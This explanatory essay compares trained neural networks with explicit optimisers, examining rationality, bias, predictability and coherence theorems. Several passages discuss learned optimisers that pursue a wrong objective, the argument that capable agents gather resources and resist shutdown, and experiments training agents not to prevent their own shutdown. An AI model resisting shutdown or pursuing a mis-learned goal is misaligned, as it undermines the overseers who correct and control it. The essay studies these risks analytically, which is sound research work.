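# Are AI decisions rational, unbiased and predictable? Trained neural networks compared with formal optimisation

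## What an explicit optimiser does and what a trained network does

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now plan deliveries, screen job applicants, advise patients and write software, and people often describe their decisions as rational, unbiased and predictable. That description comes from an older kind of program, the explicit optimiser, which compares options by a stated objective and returns the best it finds. Route planners and factory schedulers work this way. Most systems now called AI, including the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights to fit data or to earn reward, and nobody writes the decision rule by hand. The trained network may or may not behave like an optimiser, and researchers have to find out which.

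They also have to define what they mean by "rational". AI researchers have pursued rational agents since the 1950s, but the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent.

### One decision, made two ways

Suppose a delivery van can take one of three routes. The road through town takes 96 minutes, the ring road 101 and the river road 104. An explicit optimiser lists the three routes, looks up how long each takes and returns the quickest, the town road. If roadworks increase the town road's time to 110 minutes, the next run returns the ring road, even if no van has ever gone that way. Anyone can see the reason for the choice by comparing the times.

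With three options, this is trivial. If the program must also choose the order of the forty stops, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, too many for any computer to list. Routing software rules out whole groups of sequences at once, or improves one sequence step by step, and sometimes stops before it has proved that nothing better exists. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes classical AI researchers as working this way, writing programs that would reach the rational choice given enough time, then using shortcuts and approximations to get close to it in the time available.

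Given the same morning, a trained network takes in a description of the case (the addresses, the hour, the weather) as a row of numbers, multiplies and combines them through many layers of weights, and produces a score for each route. The weights come from past cases, say several thousand mornings on which a human dispatcher picked a route. Whenever the scores favour a route the dispatcher did not take, training adjusts the weights slightly towards the dispatcher's choice. The finished network may pick the ring road on Fridays because dispatchers did. That would be a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives good answers in common cases without computing the best one. The network need not represent driving time at all, and its response to the roadworks depends on whether the past cases included anything similar.

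The comparison does not always favour the optimiser. Amazon gives its drivers computed routes, but the drivers often depart from them. They know where to park, which roads are hard to navigate and which stops go well together. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) quotes a passage in which Amazon's science blog acknowledged that existing optimisation models leave such things out. Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest to predict the order in which drivers actually make their stops, and *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that it drew 229 teams.

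Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, fitted a model to 6,112 past routes from the contest and tested it on 3,072 others. Drivers tended to finish one zone before starting the next, even when crossing back and forth would have been shorter. On the contest's error score, where zero is a perfect match, a model based on distance alone scored 0.063. Learning the drivers' implicit costs of travel between zones lowered this to 0.057, and adding a learned reward for staying within a cluster of zones lowered it to 0.053. The score measures how closely a model's routes match the drivers' routes, so it cannot show that the drivers' routes were better, and the drivers had started from Amazon's computed tours. The improvement does show that the stated cost left out something experienced drivers regularly act on, and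 that some of it can be learned from their past decisions.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a network trained mostly on text. Training begins with next-word prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, moves all the weights a tiny step, and goes on to the next example.

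Training on billions or trillions of examples produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls a base model. Developers then refine it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct.

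A trained model answers a question by sampling: it computes probabilities for the next piece of the answer, draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the model, asked to name the best route in one word, gives "town" a probability of 0.6, "ring" 0.3 and "river" 0.1. Two runs on the same question will give the same answer 46 per cent of the time. Operators can make the most likely answer more likely by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving it from its neutral value changes the probabilities to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two runs then match about 65 per cent of the time. In longer answers, an early draw affects all the later ones. Sampling is one reason why, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, current systems can give inconsistent outputs to identical inputs.

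### Being optimised and being an optimiser

Training is itself explicit optimisation. It searches through possible weights for ones that do better on a stated objective, the penalty or the reward. The trained network does not necessarily pursue that objective, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A network that classifies images is generally not an optimiser either, because although training selected it for low error, it does not search for low error when it labels a photograph.

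The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives a minimal example. A network with no input must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until the network always picks left. If the rewards are swapped after training stops, the network keeps picking left indefinitely. Reward shaped its weights, but nothing in the network represents reward or computes how to get it. An explicit optimiser with access to the new rewards would switch immediately.

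A trained network can still turn out to be an optimiser. The usual reason to expect this, given in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that a model that must cope with a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorising one for each situation. This applies to next-word prediction as well as reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimiser for a search or planning process that training has produced inside a network. A plainer term is learned optimiser. They compare this to evolution, which gave plants fixed heuristics but gave humans brains that plan, often for ends other than leaving descendants.

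A learned optimiser may also have the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward does not favour one objective over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the system may navigate competently to the furniture instead of the doors.

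Researchers disagree about whether the test for an optimiser should concern a system's inner workings. Hubinger and colleagues think it must, since a bottle cap and a planner can produce the same result. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) instead defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices: it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such a system qualifies even if it contains no search and no explicit representation of reward. Outsiders can run this behavioural test on a closed commercial model, but a finite set of trials is usually compatible with several inner mechanisms, which may behave differently in the next situation. Looking inside helps distinguish them, and researchers have found signs of planning in some networks. But even finding search would not settle whether a system has a coherent objective.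 Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have one, and say this assumption needs more work.

### Systems that mix the two

Many systems in use combine a part fitted to data with a part that searches for a solution. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* describes a contest entry that used past data to find what good tours have in common, then gave those features to a conventional routing solver as constraints. Holani and colleagues similarly took the costs from data and used an explicit optimiser to find the lowest-cost tour.

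When a language model is combined with an explicit optimiser, the model usually runs the optimiser as a separate program. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a computer, and the resulting agent can write a routing program, run it and report the answer. So-called reasoning models also produce a long working text before they answer, in which they may list and compare options.

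When a language model uses a solver, each determines a different part of the decision. If the model writes a program to minimise driving time, the program will return the fastest route for the figures it contains, but the model still produced both the objective and the figures by sampling. Written working constrains the answer less than a solver does. A model can write down the costs of three routes correctly and then name one that is not the cheapest, because the final line is also sampled.

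### Four meanings of "rational"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry distinguishes seven notions of rationality and raises the question of whether to retire the word. Four senses matter most when the word is applied to machines.

Valid inference means that conclusions follow from premises. If the town road crosses the bridge and the bridge is shut, the town road can't be used. A program can make valid inferences flawlessly even when its premises are false.

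A second sense concerns beliefs that fit the evidence. In a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at 80 per cent. On the standard analysis it is 12/29, or about 41 per cent, because there are so many more green cabs to mistake for blue ones.

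Coherent preferences are preferences that don't contradict each other. A dispatcher who prefers the town route to the ring route, the ring route to the river route, and the river route to the town route has no best option, because these preferences form a cycle. Coherence is a weak requirement, which even someone who always prefers the longest route meets. It matters because theorems show that preferences meeting a few such conditions can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

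The last sense is effective pursuit of a goal, such as delivering the parcels under varied conditions with the time and information available. Heuristics can do better by this standard than their reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that very simple rules, such as deciding by the most informative cue alone, have predicted new cases better than a standard statistical method, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from. It adds that meeting a standard of coherence can interfere with accuracy.

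An exact optimiser with a fixed cost function has valid inference and coherent preferences by construction. The accuracy of its beliefs depends on its data, and its effectiveness depends on whether someone wrote down the right objective. A trained network has none of these four properties by construction, though training may produce a good deal of any of them. Neither design addresses whether the goal was worth having, which the sociologist Max Weber called substantive rationality.

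### Three meanings of "biased"

Statistical bias is error that is the same on every attempt. The 2022 guidance on AI bias from NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. If a journey lasts 30 minutes, a program that always predicts 25 has a bias of five minutes and no variance. A program that predicts 25 on half the days and 35 on the rest has no bias but a variance of 25. The two are equally bad by the usual measure, average squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance.

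A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm of reasoning. When Tversky and Kahneman described public health programmes by how many people they would save, 72 per cent of respondents preferred a guaranteed result to a gamble. When they described the same programmes by how many people would die, 78 per cent preferred the gamble.

Social bias means treating people differently because of their group when group membership should not matter. It can occur without ill will. NIST describes institutions that disadvantage a group simply because most people in them follow the existing rules, and US law recognises "disparate impact", where a policy that appears neutral harms a protected group more than others.

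An optimiser can be perfectly logical and still be biased in this social sense. Suppose the town road is the fastest because it leaves a district called Eastgate until last. On a typical day this makes six parcels there late, compared with four by the ring road and one by the river road. The program minimises minutes, so it picks the town road every day. If most Eastgate residents belong to one ethnic minority, that minority gets the late parcels, even though ethnicity isn't part of the calculation. If the program adds two minutes for each late parcel, the totals become 108 for the town road, 109 for the ring road and 106 for the river road, so the same search picks the river road. Data can cause similar harm. If the company has seldom delivered to Eastgate and its software fills the gaps with overcautious travel times, the statistical bias in those estimates leads to social bias in the service.

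Amazon's free same-day delivery was a similar case in 2016. Bloomberg journalists mapped the service and found that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered it (MIT Technology Review, 2016). In Boston, the service left out Roxbury, a central neighbourhood about 59 per cent black, but covered the postal districts on every side; Fortune (2016) reported that Amazon then changed course. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg had no evidence that Amazon used race in its decisions, and a spokesman said the company had looked first at areas with many Prime subscribers. A sensible commercial criterion was enough to produce the pattern, whether software or a planning team drew the map.

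### Three things to predict

"Predictable" is also ambiguous, because one can try to predict average performance, an outcome or a particular act. For the delivery company, these would be the share of parcels that arrive late over a year, whether today's van will finish by six, and which street it will turn into next.

The quality of an explicit optimiser's answer can be much easier to predict than the answer itself. Someone who trusts a route-planning solver and its data knows in advance that no permitted route will be faster than the one it returns, but may not know which route that is until the program has run. With a trained network, developers usually start by measuring its error rate on a large set of cases. They expect the same rate on new cases, which is reasonable as long as those resemble the old ones.

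Sampling further limits forecasts of single acts. The language model that gave the town road a probability of 0.6 will name it about 600 times in a thousand runs, give or take 15. But for any single run, even a forecaster who knows every weight in the network and lacks only the random draws can do no better than predict "town", which will be wrong about four times in ten.

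## What theory says about calling a system rational and about predicting it

The sense of "rational" with the most developed mathematics is having coherent preferences. If a system's choices meet four conditions, a single table of numbers summarises them and predicts choices nobody has yet observed. Several writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently capable system will meet these conditions, whatever is inside it. If they are right, we can answer much of the question about trained networks without looking inside them.

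### The expected-utility theorem

The conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s. They concern lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 90 per cent chance that a parcel arrives by noon and a 10 per cent chance that it gets lost. An agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M, written L ≽ M, if it finds L at least as good. There are four axioms:

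- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M and another is worse. Nothing is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers L to M, it also prefers a given chance of L to the same chance of M, when the rest of the gamble is identical.

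Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem that follows. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome ω a number such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

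For example, say a customer's utility is 1 for delivery by noon and 0 for a lost parcel. If the customer finds a certain evening delivery exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of noon delivery and a 30 per cent chance of loss, evening delivery has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of noon or evening delivery then has an expected utility of 0.85, while an 80 per cent chance of noon delivery with a 20 per cent chance of loss has 0.80. A customer who satisfies the axioms must therefore choose the first lottery over the second, even if they have never faced that choice before. The same three utilities determine every other choice among lotteries over these outcomes.

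The customer doesn't need to calculate anything. The theorem guarantees only that the customer chooses as if maximising expected utility, so it applies equally to an explicit optimiser and to someone whose habits happen to satisfy the axioms. It also doesn't require maximising expected money. Someone who values each extra pound slightly less than the last can turn down a gamble with a higher average payoff than the alternative and still satisfy every axiom.

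### Money pumps

The usual argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers van A to van B, van B to van C and van C to van A, each strongly enough to pay £10 to swap. It owns van C and has £100. A dealer offers it van B in exchange for van C and £10, then van A for van B and £10, then van C for van A and £10. The agent accepts all three offers, so it owns van C again but has only £70. After ten trades it has spent its £100 and owns van B, which it could have had for £10 by stopping after the first trade.

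An agent that foresaw this might refuse the first trade. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore sets a harder test, in which the agent must know the whole decision problem in advance and still pay for something it could have had for free. A dealer can set up such a case with three offers. On Monday the agent may buy van A for £10. If it declines, it may take van B for free on Tuesday. If it declines again, it may take either A or C for free on Wednesday.

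The agent reasons backwards. On Wednesday it would take C, because it prefers C to A. Tuesday's choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. So on Monday it is choosing between A for £10 and B for free, and it pays £10 for a van that would have been free on Wednesday. An agent that ranked the vans A, B, C without a cycle would have waited.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) summarises the argument that AI safety writers have built on such cases. According to this argument, an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such strategies, so they will act as expected-utility maximisers. Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Its supporters usually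 also infer that such agents will gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

Levine describes two pressures that could make this happen without anyone designing it. Agents that trade in circles get poorer, so competition may remove them. Reinforcement learning also penalises waste, although the agent need not adopt the reward as its own goal, as the lever example showed. A delivery agent rewarded for delivering parcels gets less reward if it drives in circles, so training will tend to remove the circling.

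### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion doesn't rule out any behaviour. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever twitch it in fact makes after each possible history of the world, and 0 to everything else. The same reasoning applies to the agent with the vans, if it wanted to own B after the first trade, A after the second and C after the third. Preferences that change with what has already happened can be ordinary. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has spent money to end up in the same place, but wanted the trip and so hasn't been exploited by the airline.

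The axioms therefore rule out no behaviour until someone decides what counts as an outcome. The agent with the cycle fails them if outcomes are vans and pounds, but no agent can fail them if outcomes are whole histories. Anyone who tests an AI system for coherence has to make this decision, and a verdict of "incoherent" always depends on how the outcomes were described. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for instance, fits utilities to language models' choices between outcomes that the researchers described.

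Grace gives two replies to Shah's argument. First, the argument concerns what is logically possible, while a forecast concerns what is likely. A theorem that excludes no behaviour can still point to a pressure that makes some behaviours more common. Second, coherence depends on what goes on inside an agent as well as on what it does. She imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for attending only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what is in effect the original membership, because they can't attend the morning classes.

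An observer could explain the assistant's choices by inventing a preference for that exact sequence of deals. Suppose instead that the assistant actually prefers both better memberships and saving money, but weighs them differently from one deal to the next. Then its preference for saving money gives it, or its makers, a reason to correct the inconsistency, and the correction will change what it does. Grace expects that such corrections usually produce a more consistent version of the existing preferences. The assistant would settle on a consistent price for morning classes, and would be unlikely to develop a preference for buying memberships in a particular order.

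Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, that it has not made humans coherent, and that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing inside it that works like a preference. Hägele and colleagues (2026) also doubt the tendency, because optimisers are rare among possible dynamical systems. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed. In an exchange below Thornley's essay, he maintains only that those arguments have to come from somewhere other than the theorems. On this point the two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. For a trained network, Grace's reply shifts the question from the network's choices to its internal workings, which the theorem does not cover.

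### Agents that decline to compare

Thornley disputes a different step. He found that none of the theorems people cite proves what it is cited for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, shows that avoiding dominated policies amounts to maximising expected utility, but only for agents that already have complete and transitive preferences.

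Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness axiom. An agent might have no preference between two things without being indifferent between them, and a small bonus reveals the difference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot has a dollar added to it. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has no utility function, because no pair of numbers for the egg and the album could produce this pattern.

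A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The agent owns the egg, and the dealer offers to swap it for the album. The agent has no preference between the two, so it might accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent also has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so it might accept again. It would then have its original egg and one dollar less.

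The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. Following this rule does not require it to act against a preference, because it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proves that this holds generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. The result also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

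Shah replied with a small theorem that an agent cannot have cyclic preferences if it puts a price on every swap and nobody can drain its money through a series of trades. He granted that no theorem meets Thornley's stricter definition, which allows only the assumption that the agent avoids dominated strategies, but he found the definition odd. Thornley answered that Shah's theorem only rules out cycles, and that expected-utility maximisation requires more. They came to agree about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

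Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences will not last. They imagine themselves, John and David, sharing a pizza, with each able to veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it best. John therefore refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They can get stuck with mushroom even though accepting both swaps would have got them pepperoni.

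Both do better on average if they sign a contract beforehand. The contract sets a probability that John gives up his veto on the first swap and a probability that David gives up his on the second. With the right probabilities, they can keep the number of anchovy pizzas the same and replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones. Once both have given up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

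The weak point in Wentworth and Lorell's argument is that their agents look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley answered that an agent able to foresee both swaps would accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni and would need no contract. An agent that cannot foresee them never notices what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this. They point out that the combination makes sense if an agent that trades without foresight is shaped by a designer or training process that takes results into account, which describes many trained networks fairly well. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* gives another reason to doubt that preference gaps are harmless. It argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with such gaps will violate transitivity, provided the theory accepts that an agent should not prefer one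 option to another that never does worse.

There is now some experimental evidence that training can produce agents of roughly the kind Thornley has in mind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. They wanted an agent that prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long, so that it has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. The agents came close to the best possible score both for doing the task and for choosing evenly among the available lengths. However, they could have chosen evenly because they were merely indifferent, in which case a small bonus for one option would change their choice. The design requires a lack of preference that persists despite such a bonus. Gridworld agents are also very different from commercial language models. Even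 so, these results are evidence against the idea that a competent system must rank every option.

Gaps in preferences also make rationality harder to test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational chooser can look less than fully rational if it has to state a preference between things it cannot compare. A tester who allows only "A" or "B" and gets different answers on different days can't tell whether the chooser is confused or has no preference.

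### Goals and mistakes look alike from outside

All this assumes that an observer can work out what an agent prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone never settles this. They were writing about machines that try to learn what humans want, but the argument covers any system that someone watches from outside. They divide the system into a reward function, which encodes its goal, and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and contains all of its skill and all of its biases. The observer sees only the actions. Take the delivery program that always picks the quickest route:

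- It wants to save time, and it always picks the best route for its goal.
- It wants to waste time, and it always picks the worst route for its goal.

Both descriptions predict the town road on an ordinary day and the ring road during the roadworks. They also agree in every other case, so further observation cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour when given that goal. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce the observed behaviour anyway.

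Without assumptions about the planner, an assistant that acts on the inferred goal can't rule out that the true goal is one under which its help would do at least half of the greatest possible damage.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not rule out the wasteful router. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and goal that reproduces the behaviour must contain the information in that behaviour, so its description can hardly be much shorter than that of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. In the first, the system has no goal and simply does what it does. In the second, which is Shah's twitching robot, its goal at every moment is to perform the action it performs, and it always succeeds. In the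 third, its goal is to avoid every action it performs, and it always fails.

A sensible description of a person is longer than any of these, because it has to specify the person's biases. Experiments have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affect what people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would include the size of that effect for every product. Reversing both the planner and the goal adds only two minus signs to any description. Simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs over the sensible one, and barely distinguishes the sensible one from its opposite.

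The argument has two weaknesses, both of which appear in the paper. First, the length of a description depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest, so the result holds only for "reasonable" languages. Second, the step from "a sensible description contains a lot of detail" to "it is not close to the simplest" is a conjecture, supported by examples. The simpler theorem, that behaviour fits any goal, has neither weakness.

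People do read each other's goals successfully, so they must be adding something to what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, a belief about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. With such an assumption, behaviour can reveal a great deal. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that shows how an observer who knows an agent's goal can infer its picture of the world. Suppose an observer knows that a dispatcher minimises expected driving time and expects the town road to take 96 minutes when clear and the ring road 101. The observer varies the announced chance of roadworks on the town road and sees the dispatcher switch to the ring road when it passes 36 per cent. The expected delay at that point must equal the five-minute difference, so the dispatcher believes that roadworks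 add about 14 minutes.

Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, if an agent does well under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, its behaviour reveals an approximately correct causal model of them. If the agent always makes the best possible choice, the model is exact. But an observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its model cannot work out both from its behaviour, because many combinations of goal and model produce the same actions.

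The difficulty does not arise with an explicit optimiser, because its objective and its search procedure are separate pieces of code that anyone can read. Developers of a trained network can examine its weights and training data as well as its behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not cover that extra evidence. The theorem applies to outsiders who know a commercial model only through its answers. They need an assumption about the model's objective before they can call a choice that looks bad a mistake.

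### Rationality as a useful way to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used an assumption of this sort to define what it is to have beliefs and goals, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, or from what its maker designed it to do, as people do with alarm clocks. One can also treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance, and people use it when they play against a chess computer. On his view, a system has beliefs and goals if the method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and no further inner fact is needed.

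The twitching robot is not a problem for this account. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, observes that a utility function for the robot would be longer than a plain description of its movements and would predict nothing more. For a strong chess program, "it wants to win" is very short and predicts a lot. The account also rules out the wasteful-router description, which predicts exactly as well as the time-saving one, because Dennett's stance already assumes that the system is good at getting what it wants.

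The drawback is that "rational" becomes a matter of degree and depends on circumstances. Levine gives the example of a thermostat, which seems to want a warm room. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room, and the colder the room gets, the harder it will run the air conditioner. Describing the thermostat as wanting warmth predicts its behaviour only while the wiring stays the same. Similarly, describing a network trained on dispatchers' choices as wanting the quickest route might predict its behaviour very well on most mornings but fail on Fridays, when it copies an old habit.

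Levine thinks the old objection that software has no goals is right about calculators and compilers, but that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. We can measure how useful the stance is for a particular system by writing down what a rational agent with the supposed goal would do in a range of cases, including unusual ones, and counting how often the system does it. A high score would justify calling the system rational over that range, whatever its inner mechanism.

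### Foreseeing the win but not the move

The intentional stance tends to predict outcomes better than it predicts individual actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this point about chess in essays from 2008. Someone watching a much stronger player can be confident that the player will win but have little idea what the next move will be. Anyone who could always predict the next move would be just as strong, because they could play it themselves. Yudkowsky credits the idea to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who found that he could not write convincing characters much cleverer than himself.

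An amateur can use two published chess ratings to forecast how well one player will score against another, without understanding the game. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 per cent.

An observer can forecast that a stronger chess player will win by knowing only the player's goal and level of skill. Some of the player's moves are predictable too. Beginners can predict a forced recapture, and a forecaster can guess half of a grandmaster's moves without being a grandmaster. But forecasting the win requires a clear goal, which the rules of chess define, and a measure of the player's skill, which comes from thousands of earlier games. Most settings provide neither. Nobody may know exactly what an AI agent managing a warehouse is aiming at, and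 it may be brilliant at some parts of the job and poor at others. An observer may then be unable to predict either its actions or the result.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of such a system, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person.

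If making the same decisions means having the same intelligence, the argument rules out perfect, unaided prediction of everything the system does. People might still predict most of its decisions, assign accurate probabilities to them, or know that it will never exceed a speed limit because a separate device cuts the motor. They might also run a copy of the system and see what it does, which requires a computer but no special intelligence.

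The argument also doesn't apply to systems that are not smarter than people. Some of those are hard to predict for other reasons. For example, a mediocre network that has learned odd heuristics can surprise everyone by making mistakes no person would make. Unpredictability is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and a fully predictable system, such as a pocket calculator, need not be stupid.

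### What a computer can check in advance

Another supposed barrier to prediction comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever recommends the river road. To test whether another program stops, one could write a new program that runs it and then recommends the river road. Applying the checker to the new program would show whether the first one stops, which Turing proved impossible in general.

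Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, including programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. It does not rule out proving things about what a particular AI system will do. A network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each piece of output, and then it stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle one could try them all and record the results.

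That is infeasible in practice, because a language model that recognises 50,000 different pieces of text and reads 1,000 of them at a time has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. If the model can also run programs and store notes without limit, the combined system begins to resemble the kind that Rice's theorem does cover.

Some methods avoid trying every input, but they can still be slow. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, considers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. It proves that deciding whether any input in a given range makes such a network produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check, but unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can quickly find an offending input or rule one out for every network.

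The proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such expression for each condition in a puzzle, and the total can equal the number of conditions only if some input satisfies them all. A fast method for checking whether the network can reach that total would therefore also solve every puzzle of this type quickly, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for half a century.

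Checking a network is hard because each ReLU can either pass on its input or return zero, so the number of possible combinations doubles with each added ReLU. Once the state of every ReLU is known, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic and easy to check. Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their program avoided checking most of these and proved several useful properties, though some of the proofs took hours. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and real networks are often easier. Still, today's language models have many millions of such units or more complicated ones. Someone also has to state a property precisely before a program can check it, and "gives sensible advice" is much harder to define than "does not advise a left turn when the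 other aircraft is on the left".

### Repeatable in principle

A system that nobody can predict may still behave the same way when it is run again. The random draws in sampling come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. A network is therefore repeatable in principle if its weights, input and seed are fixed. Its operator could also set the temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most likely next piece and needs no random draws.

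In practice, commercial models often give varying answers even then. To investigate why, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model with 235 billion weights to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All thousand were identical for the first 102 pieces of text, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

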